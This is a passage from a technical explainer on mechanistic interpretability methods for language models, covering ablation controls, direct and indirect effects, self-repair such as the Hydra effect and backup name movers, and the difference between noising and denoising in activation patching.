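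$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control ablated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{set ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}.$$

The control can considerably change how we interpret a drop in performance. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, replacing the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule with average values lowered performance by a mean of 7.88%. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the drop had little to do with which units the researchers chose.

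Huang picked the top five heads on one half of the copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half, which keeps lucky selections from inflating the results. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the top five.

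These heads clearly matter to the copying task, but their importance may not be specific to copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying. The top five had an average difference of 0.139 nats, and 7.8% of random draws had a difference at least as large ($p = 0.078$). In a larger rerun, planned in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$). But in DistilGPT2, the selected heads were clearly more important for copying than for addition ($p = 0.001$). Addition is a weak comparison because neither model can do it. A task that the models perform well would be a better test of specificity. Huang used only zero ablation, so the worry about strange activations applies here too.

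### Components that make things worse

Removing some components has a positive total effect on the logit difference, which means the network does better without them. Researchers call these negative components. The standard example is the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit on IOI.

A component that harms performance on the test prompts may be useful on other text, which could explain why training leaves it in place. Li and Janson point out that a model can lose some performance on one kind of text in exchange for better performance on others.

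Whether removing a component helps or hurts can even depend on how the model is scored. Park and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, a model whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch off. With reasoning off, they zeroed a group of heads that appeared only in the circuits for that mode. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and fell from 67.4% to 61.4% on AMC. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is about two problems. When the researchers allowed many attempts at each AIME problem, the intact model did slightly better.

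Opposing contributions are common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the direct contributions of single neurons and attention channels for and against the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against it were typically seven times as large as the net total. These sums don't measure the effects of ablation, but they show how much cancellation a final score can hide.

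When components cancel each other out, recovering a higher percentage of performance does not mean that an explanation of the network is more complete. Suppose that two helpful components each add 4 to the logit difference, a negative component subtracts 4, and no other component affects it. The intact network scores 4. Keeping one helpful component and ablating the rest also gives 4, a recovery of 100%, although this leaves out half of the helpful contribution and all of the harmful one. Keeping both helpful components gives 8, a recovery of 200%, even though the negative component is still missing.

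Heimersheim and Nanda described this as an unsolved problem in 2024. A partial remedy is to score the KL divergence from the original output, which counts any change as an error, whether it makes the answer more or less likely. But this also counts changes unrelated to the task. In the example, it would penalise the 200% result but not the 100% one, where the output is the same as the intact network's. Ablating the three components one at a time does reveal all of them, with total effects of −4, −4 and +4, provided that no other part of the network reacts.

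## Why can a component that writes the answer be removed with little harm?

Ablating a component often changes what other parts of the network do, and these changes can hide what the component was doing. To detect them, researchers split the ablation's total effect into its direct effect on the output and its effect through other components.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let $R$ be all the other components, $r$ their outputs in the intact run, and $r_a$ the outputs they produce after an experimenter sets component $A$ to the value $a$. The direct effect changes $A$ and holds everything else at its original value:

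$$\text{DE}(A) = m(x \mid do(A = a,\, R = r)) - m(x).$$

The indirect effect leaves $A$ at its original value and gives the other components the outputs they would have had after the ablation:

$$\text{IE}(A) = m(x \mid do(A = A(x),\, R = r_a)) - m(x).$$

In the toy network with $A = 2$, $B = A + x = 3$ and $Y = A + B = 5$, setting $A$ to 0 lowers $Y$ to 1, a total effect of −4. If we set $A$ to 0 but hold $B$ at 3, $Y$ falls to 3, so the direct effect is −2. If we keep $A$ at 2 but lower $B$ to 1, $Y$ again falls to 3, so the indirect effect is also −2.

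The two effects add up to the total here because $Y$ is a sum. They would not if $Y$ were a product. A transformer's logits are also close to a sum of the components' contributions, apart from the final normalisation factor $\sigma$.

### Direct logit attribution

This structure lets researchers calculate a direct effect without running an ablation. Let $z = \sum_i c_i$ be the final residual stream at the last position, where $c_i$ is what component $i$ has written, and let $w_t$ be the unembedding vector for token $t$, with the normalisation's fixed weights included. The logit of $t$ is $w_t \cdot z / \sigma$. Now replace $c_A$ with $\tilde{c}_A$ and hold both the other components and $\sigma$ at their original values:

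$$\text{DE}(A) = \frac{w_t \cdot (z - c_A + \tilde{c}_A)}{\sigma} - \frac{w_t \cdot z}{\sigma} = \frac{w_t \cdot (\tilde{c}_A - c_A)}{\sigma}.$$

With zero ablation, $\tilde{c}_A = 0$, so the direct effect is $-\,w_t \cdot c_A / \sigma$. This is the negative of direct logit attribution, $w_t \cdot c_A / \sigma$, which projects the component's output onto the answer's direction. For example, zero-ablating a component that contributes 2 to the answer's logit has a direct effect of −2. With resample ablation, the term $w_t \cdot \tilde{c}_A / \sigma$ remains, but it is usually negligible because a component's output on an unrelated prompt rarely promotes this prompt's answer. For a logit difference, $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$ replaces $w_t$.

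The method is popular because one ordinary run gives the direct contribution of every component. But only a component that writes at the last position can have a direct effect on the next token. Anything computed at an earlier position can affect that token only through a later attention head. A head that detects the repeated name at the second "John" can therefore be essential to IOI and still have a direct effect of exactly zero.

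Depth matters for a similar reason. On factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, although these layers had almost no direct effect. Very late layers acted almost entirely through their direct effects, since few layers remained to pass anything on. Surprisingly, some layers in between wrote strongly towards the answer but did little harm when ablated.

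### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the logit of the model's top answer relative to the average logit. For each attention and MLP layer, they compared the layer's direct contribution to this logit with how much the logit fell under resample ablation, which replaced the layer's output with activations from 15 other prompts.

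The researchers expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct contribution implied, because ablation removes that contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct contribution of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20 but barely changed those of the other later attention layers. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They concede the name is not quite accurate, because the network usually recovers only part of what it lost.

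Late MLP layers reacted too. In the intact network, many of them, called erasing MLPs, lower the logit of the top answer and so cancel part of what the attention layers have written. When an attention layer that promotes the answer is ablated, the erasing MLPs subtract less, which also raises the logit.

The total compensation for an ablation is the sum of all the later changes. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 1 logit would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3. Compensation tracked direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance across prompts. At that layer, almost all the compensation came from MLPs erasing less, and hardly any came from attention layers taking over.

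McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why the two kinds of reaction are easy to confuse. An input $u$ sets $x = u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

They ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when an experimenter sets $x$ to 0. One is $f = -x$, which they call erasure. The other is $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ otherwise, which they call self-repair. With $u = 5$:

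| | $f$, intact | $y$, intact | $f$ after $x = 0$ | $y$ after $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In both rows, $x$ has a direct effect of −5, an indirect effect of +5 and a total effect of 0, so the cases can't be distinguished by these three numbers. An erasing part is already active in the intact network and stops when $x$ is ablated, while the other part contributes nothing until $x$ changes and then compensates for the loss. Later papers usually count both as self-repair, because in both cases a change in a later component offsets the damage.

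### Name movers and their backups

The first known example of self-repair came from GPT-2 small. In their 2022 study of indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues identified three name mover heads, which attend from the last position to the indirect object and copy that name to the output. When they ablated these heads, the network still mostly gave the right name the higher probability, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, now wrote it.

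*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the hand-over by adding up what each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference:

| | Intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole network | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads' contributions do not add up to the last row because MLP blocks and the token's own vector also contribute.) Ablating the name movers removes a direct contribution of 2.52 but lowers the logit difference by only 0.28. Someone who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

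The backups account for 1.11 of the recovery, and the other 133 heads account for 1.17. Those 133 include the two heads that work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues had already found that these two oppose it less when the name movers are removed. Part of the recovery therefore probably comes from weaker opposition, but we can't tell how much from the group totals.

Two further experiments confirm that the backups' reaction matters. With the name movers ablated, the experimenters held the eight backups at their intact outputs so that they could not react, and the logit difference fell by another 0.57. Ablating all eleven heads together reduced it by 1.30, about twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). Either group can produce much of the logit difference when the other is missing, like the two terms of a logical OR.

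### How general is self-repair?

IOI is one narrow task, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models, on ordinary text from a training dataset. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Since the total change minus the direct change is the indirect effect, self-repair is an indirect effect that happens to have the opposite sign to the direct one.

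The researchers found self-repair in many heads in later layers, across models of different sizes and designs. The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still did some damage on average. It was also very noisy. For the same head, later components might restore little of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, which improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the effects of ablating it.

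Some of the repair came from a part that researchers often treat as a technicality, the final normalisation. The factor $\sigma$ is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If $\sigma'$ is the factor after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

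Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output. Direct logit attribution misses this because it holds $\sigma$ fixed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide, because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 when the uncapped ratios were often too extreme to average. The amount normalisation makes up for also depends on the replacement value, which is another reason to be wary of zero ablation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, $\sigma/\sigma'$ exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and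 on all of them with zero ablation.

Normalisation explains little of the IOI case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that when the normalisation factors were fixed throughout the network, removing the name movers still increased the backups' ablation effects by about 80% as much as it did when the factors were not fixed.

The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe is erasure by single neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. On any one token, a handful of such neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed from one prompt to the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top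 ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clean explanation.

It is also unclear why training would produce self-repair, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout and it also showed self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

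Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that many layers each try to improve a running guess at the next token. An earlier head that moves the name may also remove the signal that the name still needs to be moved. If someone ablates that head, the signal remains, and a later head that can also move the name responds to it. In support, they note that the backup name movers move names on other kinds of text, and start doing so on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers read. One piece of evidence against the idea is that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have replacements. Some self-repair may also just be a by-product of putting the network into states that never occur on real text, as the normalisation effect suggests.

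Partial self-repair may cause few problems for a researcher who only wants to find the main components of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they should still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified by a cut-off. On a narrow task such as IOI, the repair can also be nearly complete rather than partial.

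### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does follow a simple rule, and that earlier studies missed it because an ablation tests only one value. If a later component contributes more after an ablation, it might have switched on, or it might have been responding in fixed proportion to the ablated component all along. Telling these apart requires testing several intermediate values.

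They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has the value $a_1$ on a prompt and $a_2$ on its partner, then setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

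$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a_1 - a_2}{a_1 - a_2}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it midway between the two, so the neuron no longer separates true from false.

Every ablation applies some dose on this scale, but the experimenter usually doesn't know which. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing the value with a mean of 4 gives the intended dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of $-8/4 = -2$, which reverses the signal at twice its normal strength. For another pair with values 5 and 4, the same mean of 4 gives a dose of −1. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the new value. A prompt of the same class changes almost nothing, while one of the opposite class reverses the signal. On this account, some of the noise in earlier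 studies came from comparing different doses.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit supported the correct verdict at each dose. Their units were single neurons and other directions in the weights. To measure a unit's contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner prompt, whose core had received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the margin for the correct verdict fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution $E$ roughly followed a straight line:

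$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda.$$

The first term, the unit's own term, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and the gain is how strongly the unit responds to the core. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron had an own term of about −1.79 and a gain of −1.16. It contributed about −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the neutral dose and −0.63 when the core had its partner's value. The neuron therefore worked against the correct verdict at all three doses, and neutralising the core only weakened this effect. An experimenter who saw the neuron's contribution rise by 1.16 after neutralising the core might nonetheless record self-repair.

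Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative gains, so they offset changes in the core's signal, and 16 had positive gains, so they passed the signal on. Of the remaining 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers conclude that compensation occurs because ablation removes an opposition already present in the intact model. In the toy model's terms, it resembles erasure more than takeover.

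They also checked the idea on IOI in GPT-2 small by dosing two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, all with negative gains. One of the two heads that work against the right answer had by far the largest gain, at −0.89. The next largest, −0.13, belonged to a backup head. Two other backups had no reliable gain. The tenth head's response was curved, but it became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled the strongest negative head, which carried most of the signal to it.

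A negative gain means only that the backup's contribution grows as the name movers' signal weakens. The backup can support the right name both in the intact network and as that signal weakens.

The evidence that the response is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it is exactly linear. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted the results at $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted them better, with about a sixth of the squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer predicted it. This matters because a zero ablation can fall well outside the range where the linear rule holds.

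The main experiment also covers only one task, with a one-word answer. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about components in general. They also acknowledge that some components might have almost no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and respond only under ablation, which their results do not rule out.

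### Finding what becomes important after a removal

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from the opposite description, in which a backup lies dormant until an ablation activates it. It gives a method for finding such backups. The experimenter first names a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and then ablates every other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ present and once with $S$ removed. The score is the growth in the head's effect:

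$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the logits overall. It is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, and changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens have little effect on $\mathcal{E}$. The subtraction removes heads that were important from the start.

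A small example shows why the second round of ablations may be necessary. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, and let the answer's logit be

$$q + (1 - q)\,b,$$

where $b = 1$ is the output of a backup. Another component $n$ also has the value 1 but does not appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, changing $b$ or $n$ has no effect, and both have a gradient of zero. No score based on each component's own activation, gradient or ablation effect in the intact network can tell them apart. Once $q = 0$, removing $b$ lowers the logit from 1 to 0, and removing $n$ still does nothing.

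On IOI, the method ranked the eight known backups well above most of the other 133 candidate heads. Its ROC-AUC was 0.941, so a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best attribution score from the intact model, a refined form of attribution patching, had an AUC of 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal, without subtracting the effects from before it, gave 0.758. But only four of the method's eight top-ranked heads were known backups.

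The result depended on which heads the experimenters removed. They searched for other sets of three heads, at a similar depth, whose removal did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount. Removing those instead gave an average of about 0.40, which is worse than chance.

However, ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers gave 0.93. The backups are therefore hard to find only with scores that consider each head by itself. The correlation was less reliable than growth for identifying what the heads do. Ablating the eight most correlated heads along with the name movers matched the effect of ablating the known backups less closely than ablating the eight heads with the highest growth did.

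Evidence from beyond IOI is weaker, partly because no other circuit has a documented list of backups. Across four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, growth had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with a direct measurement of how much each head repaired. In eight other models, the experimenters removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, along with ten more chosen by each method in turn. Averaged over model families, the ten heads chosen by growth added 6.70 times as much damage as random ones, and the ten chosen by the refined attribution score, which uses only the intact model, added 6.86 times as much. Growth's clear advantage on IOI therefore did not appear in this test.

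### Switching on or letting go

The two accounts differ less than their wording suggests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also weakened the name movers in four equal steps and measured the average damage from ablating a backup at each stage. The damage was 0.047 with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090, and 0.104 once they were fully removed. The backups were therefore not fully dormant at the start, and their importance grew by nearly equal amounts, much as we would expect from a fixed gain.

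A backup that contributes nothing in the intact network can still contribute linearly more as the primary set is reduced. In the formula $q + (1 - q)\,b$, the backup contributes $0.25b$ when $q$ is lowered from 1 to 0.75, and $0.5b$ when $q$ is lowered to 0.5. The backup is dormant in the sense that its contribution starts at zero, but it also has a standing gain, because its sensitivity to the primary set is constant. A backup that switches on would show no response to a small reduction, then a sharp rise past some threshold.

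The accounts differ mainly in which components they pick out. The growth score ranks heads higher when their effect becomes larger after the removal. If a head strongly opposes the answer before the removal and stops opposing it afterward, its effect becomes smaller, so it ranks lower. Ahmad and colleagues found their largest gain in such a head. A search by growth can therefore find backups and still miss a major source of the compensation.

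One backup, head 6 in layer 10, does not clearly fit either account. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the experimenters zeroed all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable gain for this head when they dosed two of the name movers. These results need not conflict, because the experiments removed different heads by different methods, and the first measured a direct contribution while the second measured a total effect. Dosing all three name movers and recording both quantities at each step would show whether this head responds in proportion to the signal lost or only once enough of it is gone.

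## Why do noising and denoising point to different components?

Noising, like the ablations described so far, removes a component's contribution from a run that gives the right answer, to test whether the behaviour needs that component. Denoising restores a component's contribution in a run that lacks the behaviour, to test whether that is enough to produce it. A component can pass one test and completely fail the other.

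### The two procedures

To noise a component $A$, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt, saving $A$'s activation and recording the logit difference.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference there.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite $A$ with the saved activation, let every later component react, and record the new logit difference.

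Denoising exchanges the prompts. The experimenter saves $A$'s activation on the clean prompt and inserts it into a run on the corrupted one. The normalised score for denoising is the recovery defined earlier. Noising has a matching score, where $\text{LD}$ is the logit difference in an untouched run and $m$ is its value after the insertion:

$$\text{damage}(A) = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(A = a_{\text{corrupted}}))}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

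A damage of 0 means the insertion changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the logit difference all the way to the corrupted prompt's value.

In a linear network, the noising and denoising scores are always equal. For example, suppose the toy network has $A = 2x$, $B = A + x$ and $Y = A + B$. On the clean prompt $x = 1$ and $Y = 5$, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. Noising $A$ lowers $Y$ from 5 to 1, so the damage is 0.8. Denoising $A$ raises $Y$ from 0 to 4, so the recovery is also 0.8. Any difference between the scores therefore comes from components that interact non-linearly.

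Papers do not always make clear which experiment they ran. Barez and colleagues define activation patching as the original score minus the patched score, which is noising if the original prompt is the clean one. Other researchers call denoising "activation patching" or "causal tracing". According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), most methods for finding circuits rely on noising.

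### AND, OR and additive gates

Suppose that a component $C$ reads two earlier components, $A$ and $B$, and that only $C$ affects the output. $A$ and $B$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Chen and colleagues built a one-layer toy transformer in which $C$ can combine them in three ways:

| Gate | Value of $C$ | Clean run | $A$ noised | $A$ denoised | Corrupted run | Damage | Recovery |
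|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0,\, A + B - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - A - B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | $A + 1.5B$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An AND gate needs both inputs. Noising either one switches the gate off, so both get a damage score of 1. Denoising only one does nothing, because the other still has its corrupted value. An OR gate needs only one input, so noising either leaves the output unchanged and denoising either restores it fully. In the additive gate, each input adds its own contribution, so the two tests give each input the same score (0.6 for $B$). $C$ scores 1 on both tests in every case.

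The two tests are linked in a way that explains this pattern. Noising $A$ in the clean run leaves the network with $A$ corrupted and $B$ clean. Denoising $B$ in the corrupted run produces exactly the same state. As long as everything that differs between the prompts reaches the output through $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{damage}(A) = 1 - \text{recovery}(B).$$

Noising a component therefore measures how much performance drops when only the components beside it are intact, while denoising measures how much performance recovers when the component is restored and those beside it stay corrupted.

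Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND-like structure where a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like structure where parallel components can replace each other, as backup heads do. A backup usually makes up for only part of the loss, so noising a component that has a backup tends to give a reduced score rather than exactly zero.

Noising both inputs of an OR gate together would reveal them, but the experimenter has to know which components to pair. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 481 million groups of five. Denoising reveals the inputs one at a time, so the experimenter doesn't have to search through combinations.

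### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show how the two tests behave when components lie in different layers. In their example, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" (its starting vector) to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

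Noising any one of the "Nobel" embedding, the "Peace" embedding, the head or the neuron destroys the answer, so all four get high damage scores. Only denoising the neuron restores the answer. The head and the "Peace" embedding are the two inputs of an AND gate, so restoring just one is not enough. Denoising the head gives the neuron "Nobel" with a random second word, and denoising the "Peace" embedding gives it "Peace" without "Nobel".

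Restoring the neuron is enough because the network computed its clean activation from both words. That activation already includes the result of the earlier steps, so the experimenter does not need to restore the head or the embeddings. The same holds for any late component, since its clean activation was computed from the clean output of everything before it.

Denoising therefore reveals a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that together carry all the information the answer depends on. The neuron is one cross-section, the two embeddings are another, and the head and the "Peace" embedding together are a third. A sweep that denoises one component at a time will miss the last two, because each consists of two components.

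A high recovery score is therefore weak evidence when the activation is large and late in the network. In any transformer, denoising the whole residual stream after the last layer, at the last position, gives a recovery of 1 for every behaviour, because the logits depend on nothing else. This score does not show how the network computed the answer. A recovery of 0 for an early component also does not show that the component is outside the circuit.

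Path patching gives more detail because it lets a patched activation reach only one chosen later component, while the rest of the network receives the original. In the Nobel circuit, denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer. These two paths are only a cross-section of the circuit, but the head then passes its clean output to the neuron. If the experimenter instead noises every path that the answer doesn't need, the full circuit must stay clean, including the path from the head to the neuron.

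Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look the same when one patches whole components. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output through a direct path, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result.

### What the corrupted prompt changes

The results for the Nobel circuit depend on both words changing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two further kinds of corrupted prompt, each with one random word. The circuit's wiring gives these results, if the head always copies from the previous position:

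| Corrupted prompt | High damage when noised | High recovery when denoised |
|---|---|---|
| Two random words | "Nobel", "Peace", head, neuron | Neuron |
| Random word, then "Peace" | "Nobel", head, neuron | "Nobel", head, neuron |
| "Nobel", then random word | "Peace", neuron | "Peace", neuron |

With "Peace" in both prompts, one input of the AND gate is already on, so the head's clean output is enough to turn the gate on. The head's recovery rises from 0 to 1, although the network has not changed. With "Nobel" in both prompts, the head gives the same output on both, so patching it has no effect in either direction. The gate that a pair of tests suggests therefore depends on both the network and the prompts.

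Researchers use this dependence to choose what to trace in a real network. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the network completes with "Rome". Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" lets researchers trace the parts that handle the landmark. Translating the sentence into Italian instead lets them trace the parts that represent its language, and may not affect the parts that recall the fact.

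Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for components. A small change leaves more of the circuit unchanged, which makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, noising all the components outside the circuit, and checking that the behaviour survives.

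For some prompt pairs, noising and denoising give the same result. In IOI, the names can swap roles between the two prompts, so that "Mary" is the right answer to the first and "John" to the second. Running the first prompt with a head's activation from the second is then noising if the behaviour is answering "Mary" and denoising if it is answering "John". Both tests use the same run, so their scores are identical. A dataset that contains each pair in both orders therefore gives the same average for both tests. Only pairs in which one prompt lacks the behaviour, for example because it has no repeated name, can separate necessity from restoration sufficiency on average.

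The corruption also has to be strong enough to change the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if researchers corrupt a factual prompt with slightly too little random noise, the model can still complete the fact. Both scores then divide by a number close to zero, because the logit difference is nearly the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. If it is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 2.9 on the corrupted one, a patch that shifts it by 0.1 gets a perfect score.

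### Sorting the connections of GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues used these gates to classify connections in GPT-2 small. They extracted one circuit by noising and another by denoising, using IOI prompts. They labelled a connection as part of an AND gate if it appeared only in the noising circuit, as part of an OR gate if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and as additive if it appeared in both.

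To check the labels, they removed one or two connections of the same type into the same component, repeated this 30 times for each receiving component, and measured the change in the model's output with KL divergence. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one, as expected if losing one input already disables the gate. For additive gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect.

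The OR result is weak support because the labels nearly guarantee it. A connection with a large effect when noised would have entered the noising circuit, so it would not have been labelled OR. Comparing the effects of removing one and two AND connections is more informative, because the labelling did not directly determine the effect of removing a second connection.

The labels also depend on how many connections each circuit contains. If the denoising circuit is too small, it leaves out some additive connections, which then look like parts of AND gates. If it is too large, additive connections look like parts of OR gates. Chen and colleagues kept a noising circuit at 100 connections, varied the size of the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and found that their measures of mislabelling were acceptable when the sizes were about equal. They therefore assume equal sizes throughout. This is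 a practical rule, but connections near the cut-off could still change type.

They then compared the gates with the functions that earlier work had assigned to heads in the IOI circuit. OR gates almost always combined inputs from heads with the same function, which are probably interchangeable. For example, several induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, fed a single S-inhibition head, which reduces the name movers' attention to the repeated name. AND gates usually combined inputs from heads with different functions. For instance, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects duplicate tokens and one that attends to the previous token.

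Additive gates often combined early and late functions, and included the three name movers' joint contribution to the output. Additive gates contributed more to the output than the other two types of gate. These patterns make sense, since two parts doing the same job can replace each other, while two steps of a computation cannot. But the finding about functions comes from one task, one model and one search method.

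The number of gates of each type depends strongly on the method used to find the circuit. A greedy search, which tests connections one at a time and permanently drops those that seem unimportant, gave nearly equal numbers of all three types. A gradient method and a method that learns which connections to keep both gave far fewer OR connections. We therefore cannot determine the share of OR gates in GPT-2 small from any single circuit.

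OR gates may also explain why repeated searches produce different circuits. When a greedy search by noising reaches an OR gate, it drops the first input it tests, because the second still works, and must then keep the second. Which input remains depends on the order of testing or, in a learned search, on the starting values. A gradient method scores each input while the other is intact, so it tends to miss both.

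Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds. For circuits of 5,000 connections on IOI, they compared noising alone with noising and denoising together. In the learned search, two circuits found by noising alone differed from each other by an average of 509.5 more connections than two circuits found by using both. This difference was 127 connections for the greedy search and 14.5 for the gradient method, which involves fewer arbitrary choices.

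The combined circuits were therefore more stable, and removing them from the network did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size. But when used alone, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour only about as well as the noising circuits did. For this reason, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

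Causal theory has its own definitions of necessity and sufficiency, and they come close to what noising and denoising measure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define them for a cause $X$ and an effect $Y$ that are each either present (1) or absent (0). Writing $Y_{X=0}$ for the value $Y$ would have if someone set $X$ to 0,

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{X=0} = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1), \qquad \text{PS} = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0).$$

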